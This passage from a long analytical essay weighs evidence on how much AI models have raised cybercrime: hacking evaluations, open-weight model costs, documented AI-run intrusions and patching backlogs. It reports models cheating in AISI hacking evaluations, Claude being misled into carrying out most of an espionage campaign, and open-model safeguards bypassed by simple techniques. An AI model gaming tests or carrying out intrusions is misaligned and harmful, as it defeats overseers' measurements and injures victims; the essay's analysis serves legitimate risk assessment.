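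Neither Opus model ever finished the attack, and Mythos Preview was more expensive than Opus. But even if a Mythos Preview run cost ten times as much as an Opus run, that would be $850, or about $2,800 per success. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often, which would halve the cost per success to about $1,400. AISI published that result four months before Hutchins's essay appeared.

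Prices have since fallen further. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports AISI's figure of about $42 per successful run for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the full cost at a success rate of 3 in 10 is about $140 per network. That is less than 2% of Hutchins's lower figure, even though the network was better protected. If this network would also take an expert 20 hours, the expert would have to charge $7 an hour to match that cost.

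But a low price alone doesn't make a model useful. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost only $1.19 a run but completed less of The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking when it came out.

Even if human and AI attackers cost the same, a criminal can start more copies of a model more easily than he can hire more people. Attacking 1,000 networks at 20 hours each takes 20,000 hours, or about ten experts working full-time for a year. He would have to find them, trust them not to inform on him and probably share the proceeds. Skilled people willing to commit crimes are scarce, so the price of hiring one more is a poor guide to the price of hiring enough for a thousand attacks.

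Hutchins's better argument doesn't depend on the price of tokens. He thinks that on most networks, the route from one compromised machine to full control is simple enough for an ordinary script to follow. If criminals haven't written such a script because they succeed by hand, cheaper automation might not change what they do.

This is plausible for established gangs that already have competent staff. It is less convincing for newcomers, because someone has to know how to write the script and adapt it when it fails. In the RAND rerun, Claude Code did this from simple prompts. People who could never have written the script are the most likely to change their behaviour, and Hutchins's experience of successful gangs is weak evidence about them.

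### What the tests leave out

The Last Ones has no live defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. In a real company, one alarm can end the attack. If each of the 32 steps had a 2% chance of alerting someone who then stopped the intruder, about half of otherwise successful attacks would still succeed. That share falls to about a fifth at 5% per step and about 3% at 10%.

Avoiding detection is also the skill that has improved least. On Irregular's short evasion challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws. An AI that is very good at breaking in but bad at avoiding detection would do much worse against a bank with an experienced security team than its test scores suggest.

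Many organisations are not like that bank. Hutchins describes companies where security software detects the intruder and raises the alarm, but the response passes through so many people that it takes days. A test without defenders is unrealistic for well-run companies, but much less so for a firm like the furniture maker, which might have nobody watching at night.

Simulated networks also give the model advantages that a real attacker may not have. The Last Ones contains a route from the starting point to full control, so a model that keeps looking will eventually find something. A real network may have no such route, and an intruder can waste days finding that out. The model also starts with access that a real attacker would first have to steal or buy. FrontierCyber shows that models can find flaws nobody planted, but its challenges give the model a clear objective and a way to check whether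 it has succeeded.

Some high scores may come from cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. A model that gets the answer through a shortcut in the test's setup has not shown that it could break into anything else. Testers can discard such results only if they notice the cheating.

The tests also end once the model has taken control of the network or found the hidden text, so they don't cover making money from that access, which involves tasks such as finding valuable files and negotiating with the victim.

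Other omissions make AI look weaker than it is. AISI's agents work alone, without an experienced criminal who could help when they get stuck. The RAND trial paired people with AI, but the people were less skilled and used chatbots. Neither test covers a competent intruder who supervises dozens of agents and steps in where they fail. A professional gang would probably work this way, and it could do better than either the people or the agents in these experiments.

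### Who gets the uplift

Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations that used it for defense, so most criminals couldn't have bought the attacks that Hutchins priced. They have better access to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall a model once it's published.

In October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated how long criminals have to wait for open-weight models to match the best closed models at hacking. Their *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored about as high on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

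Other estimates of the gap are similar. AISI put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, and Lyptus Research put it at 5.7 months. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after the release of Mythos 5, which it matched in AISI's tests.

The gap can be much wider for a particular skill. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The best models gained full control over what the program ran with 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 did so with none. A delay of six or seven months also matters more when progress is fast. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the best closed models can handle tasks about two and a half times as long as the best open ones.

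For about half a year, then, a developer can decide who benefits from a new level of hacking ability. It can give defenders early access and try to stop everyone else from misusing it. After that, similar ability reaches people no developer has screened, including the ordinary criminals who have the most to gain from it.

Safeguards on the open models have done little to prevent this. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Their employer, Anthropic, sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But AISI had a similar experience: it got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times, and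 Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. The refusals that slowed RAND's participants in 2025 would hardly slow someone using these models.

Open-weight models can attack real software as well as practice networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can download the same models to check their own systems, but a small company without security staff is less likely to use them than a criminal who expects to profit.

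## What AI has changed in real attacks

Criminals can now download models that sometimes take over a practice network, but we can't infer from that how many criminals use them or how well they work on real victims. Most people who see real attacks up close work for companies with something to sell, either security firms selling protection or AI companies selling the models. Each company also sees only the attacks that involve its own customers or users, or that it finds on servers that attackers forgot to secure.

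### The case that little has changed

Marcus Hutchins makes the fullest case for the fourth premise in his September 2026 essay for MalwareTech. He spent over a decade as a threat intelligence analyst, studying criminals' servers and sometimes the source code of their tools, so he knows what many criminals had already automated. The essay doesn't promote a product, although he speaks at security industry conferences.

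Hutchins points out that worms spread quickly long before ChatGPT. In 1988 the Morris worm, written by a Cornell student, infected a tenth of the internet in under 24 hours. In 2003 SQL Slammer infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, fast enough for one infected machine to become a thousand in about a minute and a half. Language models are slow by comparison. Hutchins writes that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".

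These examples show that hacking was automated and fast before AI. They are weaker evidence about attacks that need adjusting along the way. A worm repeats what its author programmed and moves on if the exploit fails on a machine, whereas a language model can read the error message and try something else.

Hutchins also argues that most criminals have no reason to build anything with AI, because they can buy what they need. Besides phishing and network access, sellers offer spam, software developers and tools that disguise malware from antivirus programs. He thinks AI tends to produce average work, while the best criminal products are much better than average and cost less than maintaining one's own tools. He gives no prices to support the comparison, but it fits what is known about criminals' preference for whatever is good enough. He overlooks the possibility that sellers use AI themselves,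 in which case their customers benefit from it without using a model.

He thinks publicity makes AI attacks look more common than they are, because any attack that involves AI makes the news and ordinary phishing doesn't. Security firms and technology sites spent weeks discussing PromptLock, the supposed first AI-powered ransomware. It turned out to be a New York university's research project, and nobody had used it in a real attack.

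His main statistic is breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from a first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike suggests that AI is partly responsible for this speed, and reports an 89% increase in attacks by groups that use AI. Hutchins replies that breakout times were already falling before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and that CrowdStrike offers little evidence linking the fall to AI.

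He is right that the link is unproven. An 89% increase could still be a small number of attacks, and a group that uses AI to write emails may not break out any faster. But the trend is weaker evidence for his view than it looks. CrowdStrike's graph covers 2021 to 2025, so only the drop from 2021 to 2022 came before ChatGPT. One could fairly add the drop from 2022 to 2023, since early chatbots were bad at hacking, but two drops are too few to predict how fast intruders would have become without AI. The figures also end before the much stronger models of 2026 appeared.

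### Who uses AI, and for what

Hutchins writes that most attackers are not yet adopting generative AI. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says it is safe to assume that every attacker now uses AI somehow and has benefited. Both could be roughly right if many attackers use AI to write code and messages but few let it run an intrusion.

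Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) supports that reading. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used the company's Claude models to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used them to move through a network they had already broken into, which is the stage that Hutchins says human operators mostly handle.

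Anthropic concludes that attackers are applying AI at later and harder stages of an intrusion. The share of users it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while AI-assisted phishing fell by 8.6%.

That conclusion is plausible, but Anthropic sees only the people who use its models, and it studied only cases it had caught and could describe in detail. Suppose 33 of every 100 banned users were serious at first and 67 were minor. If 41 of the minor offenders switched to open-weight models, 33 of the remaining 59, or 56%, would be serious, even with no new serious attackers. Better detection of serious users would also raise their share. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the models and wants customers to trust its monitoring.

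The analysis also found that the least skilled users used about 16 different attack techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. That interpretation fits the rerun of RAND's trial, in which Claude Code solved challenges that had defeated novices. But the number of techniques doesn't show whether they worked, and Anthropic had no similar group without AI for comparison.

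### Intrusions run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defenses. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but few of the attacks succeeded.

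In one campaign, Claude ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, and people stepped in at only a few key moments. The techniques were ordinary. In its 2026 analysis, Anthropic counted 30, about the same number that many medium-risk users employed, but it gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100 because Claude did so much without help.

If the 80% to 90% refers to working time, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations, because each would need only 10% to 20% of the human effort. This would mainly let each attacker make more attempts, which would help a group that is short of staff a lot but make little difference to one with plenty.

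Anthropic can report what Claude did because it has the records, but it is less able to judge what the group could have achieved with people alone. A state that can afford hackers might well have broken into the same few organisations without AI. The campaign is therefore better evidence that AI can replace attackers' labour than that AI led to new victims.

A case reported by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, allows a rough comparison between AI and manual work by the same attacker. The attacker, a Chinese speaker, gave a DeepSeek model control of an attack program that took orders through the messaging app Telegram. In a session in May 2026, the model found 84 servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. One had a known flaw, but its settings blocked the exploit. The model rated Langflow a poor target, compared ten other kinds of product,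 and chose n8n, a program for automating routine work, because hundreds of thousands of servers ran it and a popular exploit was available.

The model sampled about 100 of the 25,209 n8n servers in China and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit needed an upload form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. A scan of more than 50 other servers found no such form either. The session's records end there and include no break-ins.

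The same operator used more conventional methods to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other machines. All 14 confirmed successes, among more than 460 targets, came from the work Unit 42 calls manual. The comparison is imperfect, because the operator used different flaws against different targets and may have had help from OpenAI's Codex in developing the exploits that worked.

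Unit 42 says the autonomous attacks narrowly failed, since servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable, but one could say the same of most failed attacks. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such intrusions and so has a reason to stress how close they came. Even so, the model chose a target, abandoned it and picked a better one without further instructions, which an ordinary scanner can't do.

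The model also made the mistake that revealed the campaign to Unit 42. When it started a file server, it shared the operator's entire home directory, including the exploits, the passwords for AI services and the records of its own attacks.

### From a patch to an attack without a person

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a more advanced system on 16 November. The group's researchers found the system, which they called exploit_agent, on another server that an attacker had left exposed. Exploit_agent compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, looks for the flaw that the patch removed, writes an exploit and runs it.

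A patch can reveal a flaw because it shows what the developers changed. Suppose an old version of a program lets visitors upload any file, and the new version rejects files that contain commands. Anyone who compares the two can work out that sites still running the old version will accept such a file. Skilled attackers have long made these comparisons by hand. Someone then had to write the exploit before ordinary automation could send it to thousands of sites.

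Google said the attackers had automated both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attacks on real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). Hutchins published his essay between the two statements, so he couldn't have taken the November finding into account.

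The server also held data stolen from victims. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites, and comments in the code were in Russian. Some reports went further than Google's quoted claim. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack without human involvement at any stage. But the server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and for planting webshells, which are programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely, so the stolen data doesn't prove that exploit_agent did every break-in by itself. A note in the configuration file described it as a pilot.

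Google has a wider view of attacks than most observers. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* drew on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, as well as on misuse of its Gemini models and its own research. Google sells both Mandiant's services and the models, so it gains from interest in them. Still, a server full of exploits, stolen data and configuration files is stronger evidence than a guess based on how fast or fluent an attack looked.

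Other attackers use AI for part of an intrusion. Several open-source programs let AI agents test a network's security, and criminals have adopted them. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used one of these, ARTEX, against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors since at least August, as Markovic reports. Another program, CAIRN, turned up in an intrusion in the American aerospace industry.

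The fourth premise is therefore wrong about the kind of work that attackers had already automated. Google says that the mechanics of intrusions have stayed the same and that most still rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems, which agrees with Hutchins. But with AI, an attacker can now automate the skilled work of turning a patch into a working exploit, or of choosing the next exploit after one fails.

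There is much less evidence that AI makes a typical attempt more likely to succeed. Google says current attack frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and code that help defenders detect them. The DeepSeek agent didn't break into any systems, and the campaign that used Claude had few successes. However, two of the three most detailed cases came to light because the operators left servers open. Researchers are less likely to find careful attackers, so the known cases may understate how well AI works for skilled ones.

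### How much faster attackers have become

The real cases support Hutchins's opponents most on speed, at least for attacks on newly published flaws. In late August, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut, software that manages printers. According to Riley, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after publication, a campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits was hitting hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the intruders went from their first foothold to full administrator rights within minutes.

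In an earlier Google case, an autonomous research agent called Hacktron AI discovered a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's software. The flaw's publication in February alerted attackers as well as customers. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that one group exploited it within four days and five more within a week. Their speed doesn't show that any of the six used AI, because skilled attackers could build exploits within days before language models could help.

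AI has also produced many exploits that don't work. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most were useless, according to Otto. The security company VulnCheck had noticed the same problem the year before. It tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and attributes much of the growth in their number to AI-generated code, some of it broken or misleading (VulnCheck, 2026). The useless exploits may not hinder an attacker who can test each one automatically, but counting published exploits will greatly overstate AI's effect.

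Broader statistics show a smaller change than the individual cases. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyses the flaws that VulnCheck first saw attackers use in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's publication to evidence of its use in attacks was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. The share of all the flaws analysed that were exploited on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

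Attackers seem to be reaching some flaws sooner, where they would once have taken several months. The figures don't show the increase in flaws attacked within the first month that one would expect if AI were mainly helping the fastest attackers. They end in June, before the PaperCut campaign and before Google found exploit_agent, so they can't rule out a sharper change since. Overall, the evidence suggests that AI has shortened the time from patch to attack in some campaigns, but it doesn't show that intruders generally move faster once they are inside.

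### Twice as many flaws, and how many more attacks?

Researchers have also looked at whether AI has changed the number of flaws that attackers use. Most publicly known flaws are listed in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 entries for the year by 13 November 2026. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searches account for most of the growth. The share of listed flaws that attackers had exploited reportedly stayed at about 1.4%.

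Even if the share of flaws useful to attackers stays at 1.4%, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 would raise the number of useful flaws from 700 to 1,400. Companies would then have twice as many urgent patches to install.

The direct counts suggest a smaller increase, because the share fell while the total doubled. The share was 1.9% in the first half of 2025 and 1.4% a year later, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). Over the same year, the number of flaws VulnCheck newly listed as exploited in a half-year rose only from 432 (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation*) to 495.

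The number probably hadn't reached 1,400 by November either. The public tracker Zero Day Clock, which combines several lists including VulnCheck's, showed 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or about 84 a month. Reaching 1,400 by mid-November would have taken about 290 a month from September. The 1.4% in November's news was probably the figure for the first half of the year, which nobody had yet updated to account for the many new entries in the autumn.

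Google and Talos, the research unit of the technology company Cisco, both found larger increases than VulnCheck did. Talos based its comparison on the US government's list of exploited flaws (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*), while Google made its own count.

| Count | Comparison | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's list, from Garrity | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
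| US government's list, from Hinton | October 2026 with a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google's count, from Greig | Monthly average for January to August 2026 with 2025 | Doubled between January and August | Up 67% |

The last figure comes from 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's monthly averages imply that about 96 of the 2025 flaws were zero-days, as were about 99 of the 2026 flaws, including an unusual 22 in August. The rest were N-days, about 31 in 2025 (2.6 a month) and 42 in 2026 (5.3 a month). The number of zero-days exploited each month therefore rose by about half, while the number of N-days doubled.

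Google thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches than to look for unknown flaws, which would produce this pattern. But the number of flaws published each month also doubled during 2026. If attackers used the same fraction of published flaws as before, the number of exploited N-days would have risen at the same rate, even if no attacker used AI.

Several other things could explain part of the rise:

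- More organisations may now issue catalogue numbers, so flaws that would once have had no entry are recorded.
- More firms watch for attacks. In the first half of 2026, 79 different sources were the first to report that attackers were using a particular flaw.
- Companies have installed new kinds of software. VulnCheck's list for those six months included 28 flaws in AI products.

The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can also be misleading, because attackers often start using a flaw months after its publication. Suppose developers publish 25,000 flaws every six months, and attackers exploit 2% of them, always in the following six months. Attackers then start exploiting 500 flaws each half-year, or 2% of the number published. If publications jump to 36,000, attackers still exploit only 500 that half-year, because they are working through the previous 25,000. The share drops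 to 1.4%, although each flaw is as likely to be exploited as before, and six months later the number of exploited flaws rises to 720.

These invented numbers are close to VulnCheck's real ones. The falling share could therefore mean that an increase in attacks is delayed, or that AI is mostly finding flaws nobody wants to exploit. Garrity also warns that it is too early to tell which. Talos expects the surge of new flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code.

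VulnCheck also checked 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help, and attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. That is close to the rate for all flaws, so there is no sign that AI finds unusually dangerous ones. But the sample includes only flaws that someone reported, and a criminal who finds one with AI has good reason to keep it secret. If victims' investigators later discover the flaw, they may not know that AI was involved. In one case, in May 2026, Google had "high confidence" that an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit for getting past two-factor login on an administration tool, partly because the code looked like a language model's work, Verdict reported.

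VulnCheck sells information that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits from the message that most new flaws are unimportant, just as CrowdStrike benefits from the message that attackers are getting faster. VulnCheck's numbers are still the most useful evidence against a large jump in exploitation before July 2026.

None of these counts measures the number of attacks. One exploited flaw may lead to a single break-in or to hundreds, and an attacker who uses AI to send phishing messages or guess passwords may not exploit a software flaw. Honeypots recorded almost no AI agents among millions of attempts through 2025. The number of exploited flaws has risen, but nobody has shown that AI has greatly increased the total number of attacks.

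### What counts as an AI attack

Even when we know everything about a theft, it can be hard to say how much of the loss is due to AI. Suppose hackers spend months preparing to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. They trick an employee into revealing a password, take over an AI tool that the exchange uses, and steal $6 billion.

Whether this counts as an AI attack depends on the definition, because AI is involved in only one step and that AI belongs to the victim.

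The classification matters because the theft is so large. A 2% rise in the GovAI team's estimate of yearly cybercrime damage would be $10 billion, and this imaginary theft equals 60% of that. A statistician would find a noticeable effect of AI on the year's losses if the theft were recorded as AI-enabled, but might find none if it were recorded as ordinary theft.

Neither label measures the marginal risk, which depends on what would have happened without the tool. If the attackers had a 90% chance of finding another way to steal the same amount, the tool added $600 million to the expected loss, and if they had a 50% chance, it added $3 billion. Months of preparation would suggest they were patient enough to look for another way, but outsiders would have no good method for choosing between such probabilities.

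Even the damage in the larger figure would come from a company giving an AI tool access that intruders could take over, so it would not count as harm from an AI attacker. Businesses that install more such tools may lose more to hackers, even if the hackers' methods stay the same.

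## Whether defenders can keep up

The fifth premise of the sceptical argument is that defenders adjust to any advantage AI gives attackers. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and often get them first. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while defenders have to find the flaw, write a fix and install it on every affected machine.

### When more searching helps attackers

The offense-defense balance is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides spend more, which is roughly what happens when both get better AI. In their model of zero-days, more spending helps attackers at first and defenders later.

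Suppose a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. On average:

zero-days left to the attacker = A × (N − D) ÷ N

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides search equally hard, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days left to the attacker |
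|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender each find only 10 flaws, they mostly find different ones, so the attacker can still use nearly all of those it found. When each finds 90, the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds. The turning point is when each side finds half of the flaws.

By the same formula, an attacker has to find two flaws to expect one zero-day if the defender has fixed 50 of the 100, ten if it has fixed 90, and all 100 if it has fixed 99. The last few fixes therefore add the most protection, which is encouraging for a heavily examined browser but not for a program that nobody has examined.

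Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the flaws attackers find are unrelated to those defenders find. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender. The forum sceptic who doubted that AI-assisted crime would cause $1 trillion of damage a year similarly argued that a software company spending $100 million to search its own code should find nearly everything a criminal finds with $10 million. This is a good argument for companies that can spend that much and then fix what they find.

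The model also treats every flaw that defenders find as fixed on every machine. Suppose a company installs only half of the patches. If both sides find all 100 flaws, the attacker can still use 50 of them against that company. These are no longer zero-days, because patches exist, but they work just as well. More searching by both sides always leaves the attacker with more flaws to use against this company, so there is no turning point.

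Real software also keeps gaining new flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a queue, in which defenders discover each flaw after a delay and the discovered flaws wait their turn for a patch. Attackers gather around each unpatched flaw and attract other attackers. In this model, the average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than they clear the queue, so faster patching can't make up for discovery that is too slow.

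In an example from Cosandal and colleagues, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at 0.25 and clear the queue at 0.20. Each flaw draws 34 attacks on average. The researchers then double the abilities of both sides. The queue clears at 1.20, but discovery rises only to 0.50 and attackers grow at 0.55, so the average becomes infinite. In practice, a few flaws stay open so long that they attract enormous numbers of attacks.

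The example is a useful warning that equal progress may not preserve the balance, but the progress in it is less equal than it sounds. The model doubles the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they finish and leave, so their growth rate more than triples. If both rates doubled, the growth rate would be 0.30 and the average would stay finite. The average would also stay finite if attackers gradually lost interest in old flaws, as they do in another version of the model.

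### From a discovered flaw to an installed patch

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in the remote-login software that the furniture maker uses. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* describes what usually happens next. The researcher privately tells the software's developer, which confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is, writes a patch and tests that it breaks nothing else. The developer then releases the patch with a public notice listing the affected versions. The furniture maker has to see the notice, work out whether it runs one of those versions, test the patch with its other systems and install it at a time that won't stop production.

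AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. The ratings below are rough, and mostly follow *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*:

| Step | Who does it | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Researchers or the software's maker | Much faster |
| Check the report | The software's maker | Some help, but many more reports to check |
| Write the fix | The software's maker | Faster |
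| Test and release the patch | The software's maker | Somewhat faster |
| Find the machines that need it | Each organisation using the software | Potentially faster, once someone sets up the tools |
| Test and install the patch | Each organisation using the software | Still slow |
| Update equipment that contains the software | Equipment makers, then owners | Still slow, and sometimes impossible |

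Language models found under 20% of the flaws in an academic test called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Google and Meta have both used models to write fixes for flaws that their automated tests found.

In March 2017, the developers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Staff at the credit agency Equifax installed the patch within days but overlooked one old application. Attackers began exploiting it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the attack.

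An AI that kept an inventory of Equifax's machines might well have spotted the forgotten application. But auditors had told the company years earlier to improve its inventory and automate its patching. Equifax could have done both with ordinary software, and it had not finished when the attackers arrived. A better tool would not by itself have made managers treat the job as urgent.

Old equipment can be even harder to fix. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers steal sensitive data from servers. The fix was simple, and many owners of ordinary web servers installed it quickly. But firewalls and industrial control systems contained the same code, and their owners had to wait weeks for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the fix never came. Weaknesses are harder to fix when they are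 in cryptography that many products share.

### What defenders have achieved with AI

In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered AI systems that searched open-source software for planted flaws and tried to fix them. Together they found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time, according to Schneier on Security. News reports said this was 77% of the planted flaws, and that the systems patched 61%.

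These results combine the work of all seven teams, so a company using only one of the systems would probably have done worse. Patching 61% of flaws is impressive for 2025, but it is well short of the point at which defenders have a strong advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. An attacker who found flaws at random would need fewer than three, on average, to get one that hadn't been patched. The contest also didn't require anyone to install the patches in a running business.

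Microsoft has since shown how fast a rich software company can produce fixes. It fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, as Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft usually combines many fixes in one update, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate patches. But attackers can also study each fix. They use only a small share of published flaws, but a month with so many fixes still gives them more ways into the systems of customers who are slow to update, even as it makes those who update promptly safer.

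Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they have found it harder to keep up. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes a running count. The figures for 2 November, from Anthropic (2026), show how the number shrinks at each stage:

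| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without an outside check | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Of the reported flaws, 1,862 had gone through the outside check. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked reports. It says human review limits how many flaws it can report, and some confirmed flaws have not yet been reported.

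VulnCheck judges the record much more harshly. It counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity says the result "looks like a staggering failure", noting that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 possible flaws in the two months to November but only 15 fixes.

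The two sets of numbers come from the same records. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that 217 counts the entries with the status "fixed", while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to Anthropic. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but it leaves out any flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco have found and fixed in their own products. The public record therefore covers only the part of Glasswing that depends most on volunteers.

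Even the larger number leaves a long backlog. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November, the patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Some of those reports were only days old, too recent to expect fixes for them all. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 61% of the flaws reported by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that writing fixes is not usually the bottleneck, because developers met the deadline for fixes set by Google's Project Zero research team, normally 90 days, for nearly 97% of the flaws it reported. That may be true of large companies,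 but it doesn't seem true of many volunteer projects.

Some of the unpatched flaws may not need a patch. According to VulnCheck, the developers of the file-transfer program curl decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor, and had yet to assess the other 9. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Sorting important reports from unimportant ones is a lot of work for a volunteer, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed.

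Checking flaws more carefully before reporting them seems to help. KIberblick runs its own small AI-assisted search, tests every flaw and includes evidence that others can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and developers have fixed 80% of them. The site has an interest in praising its own method, and the projects may have been easier to deal with, but the high rate suggests that maintainers can act on good reports. But careful checking takes people's time, and a shortage of that time also limits Anthropic.

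AI may also be making it more common for different people to find the same flaws. The number of entries marked as duplicates in the records rose from 2 to 1,670 between 8 September and 2 November. Garrity thinks other people are finding and fixing these flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If so, that would support the assumption that favors defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but it would also mean that attackers with similar tools can find the flaws that haven't been fixed yet. Part of the rise may be Anthropic catching up on its records, so the overlap could be smaller than it appears.

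### Why the average defender is a poor guide

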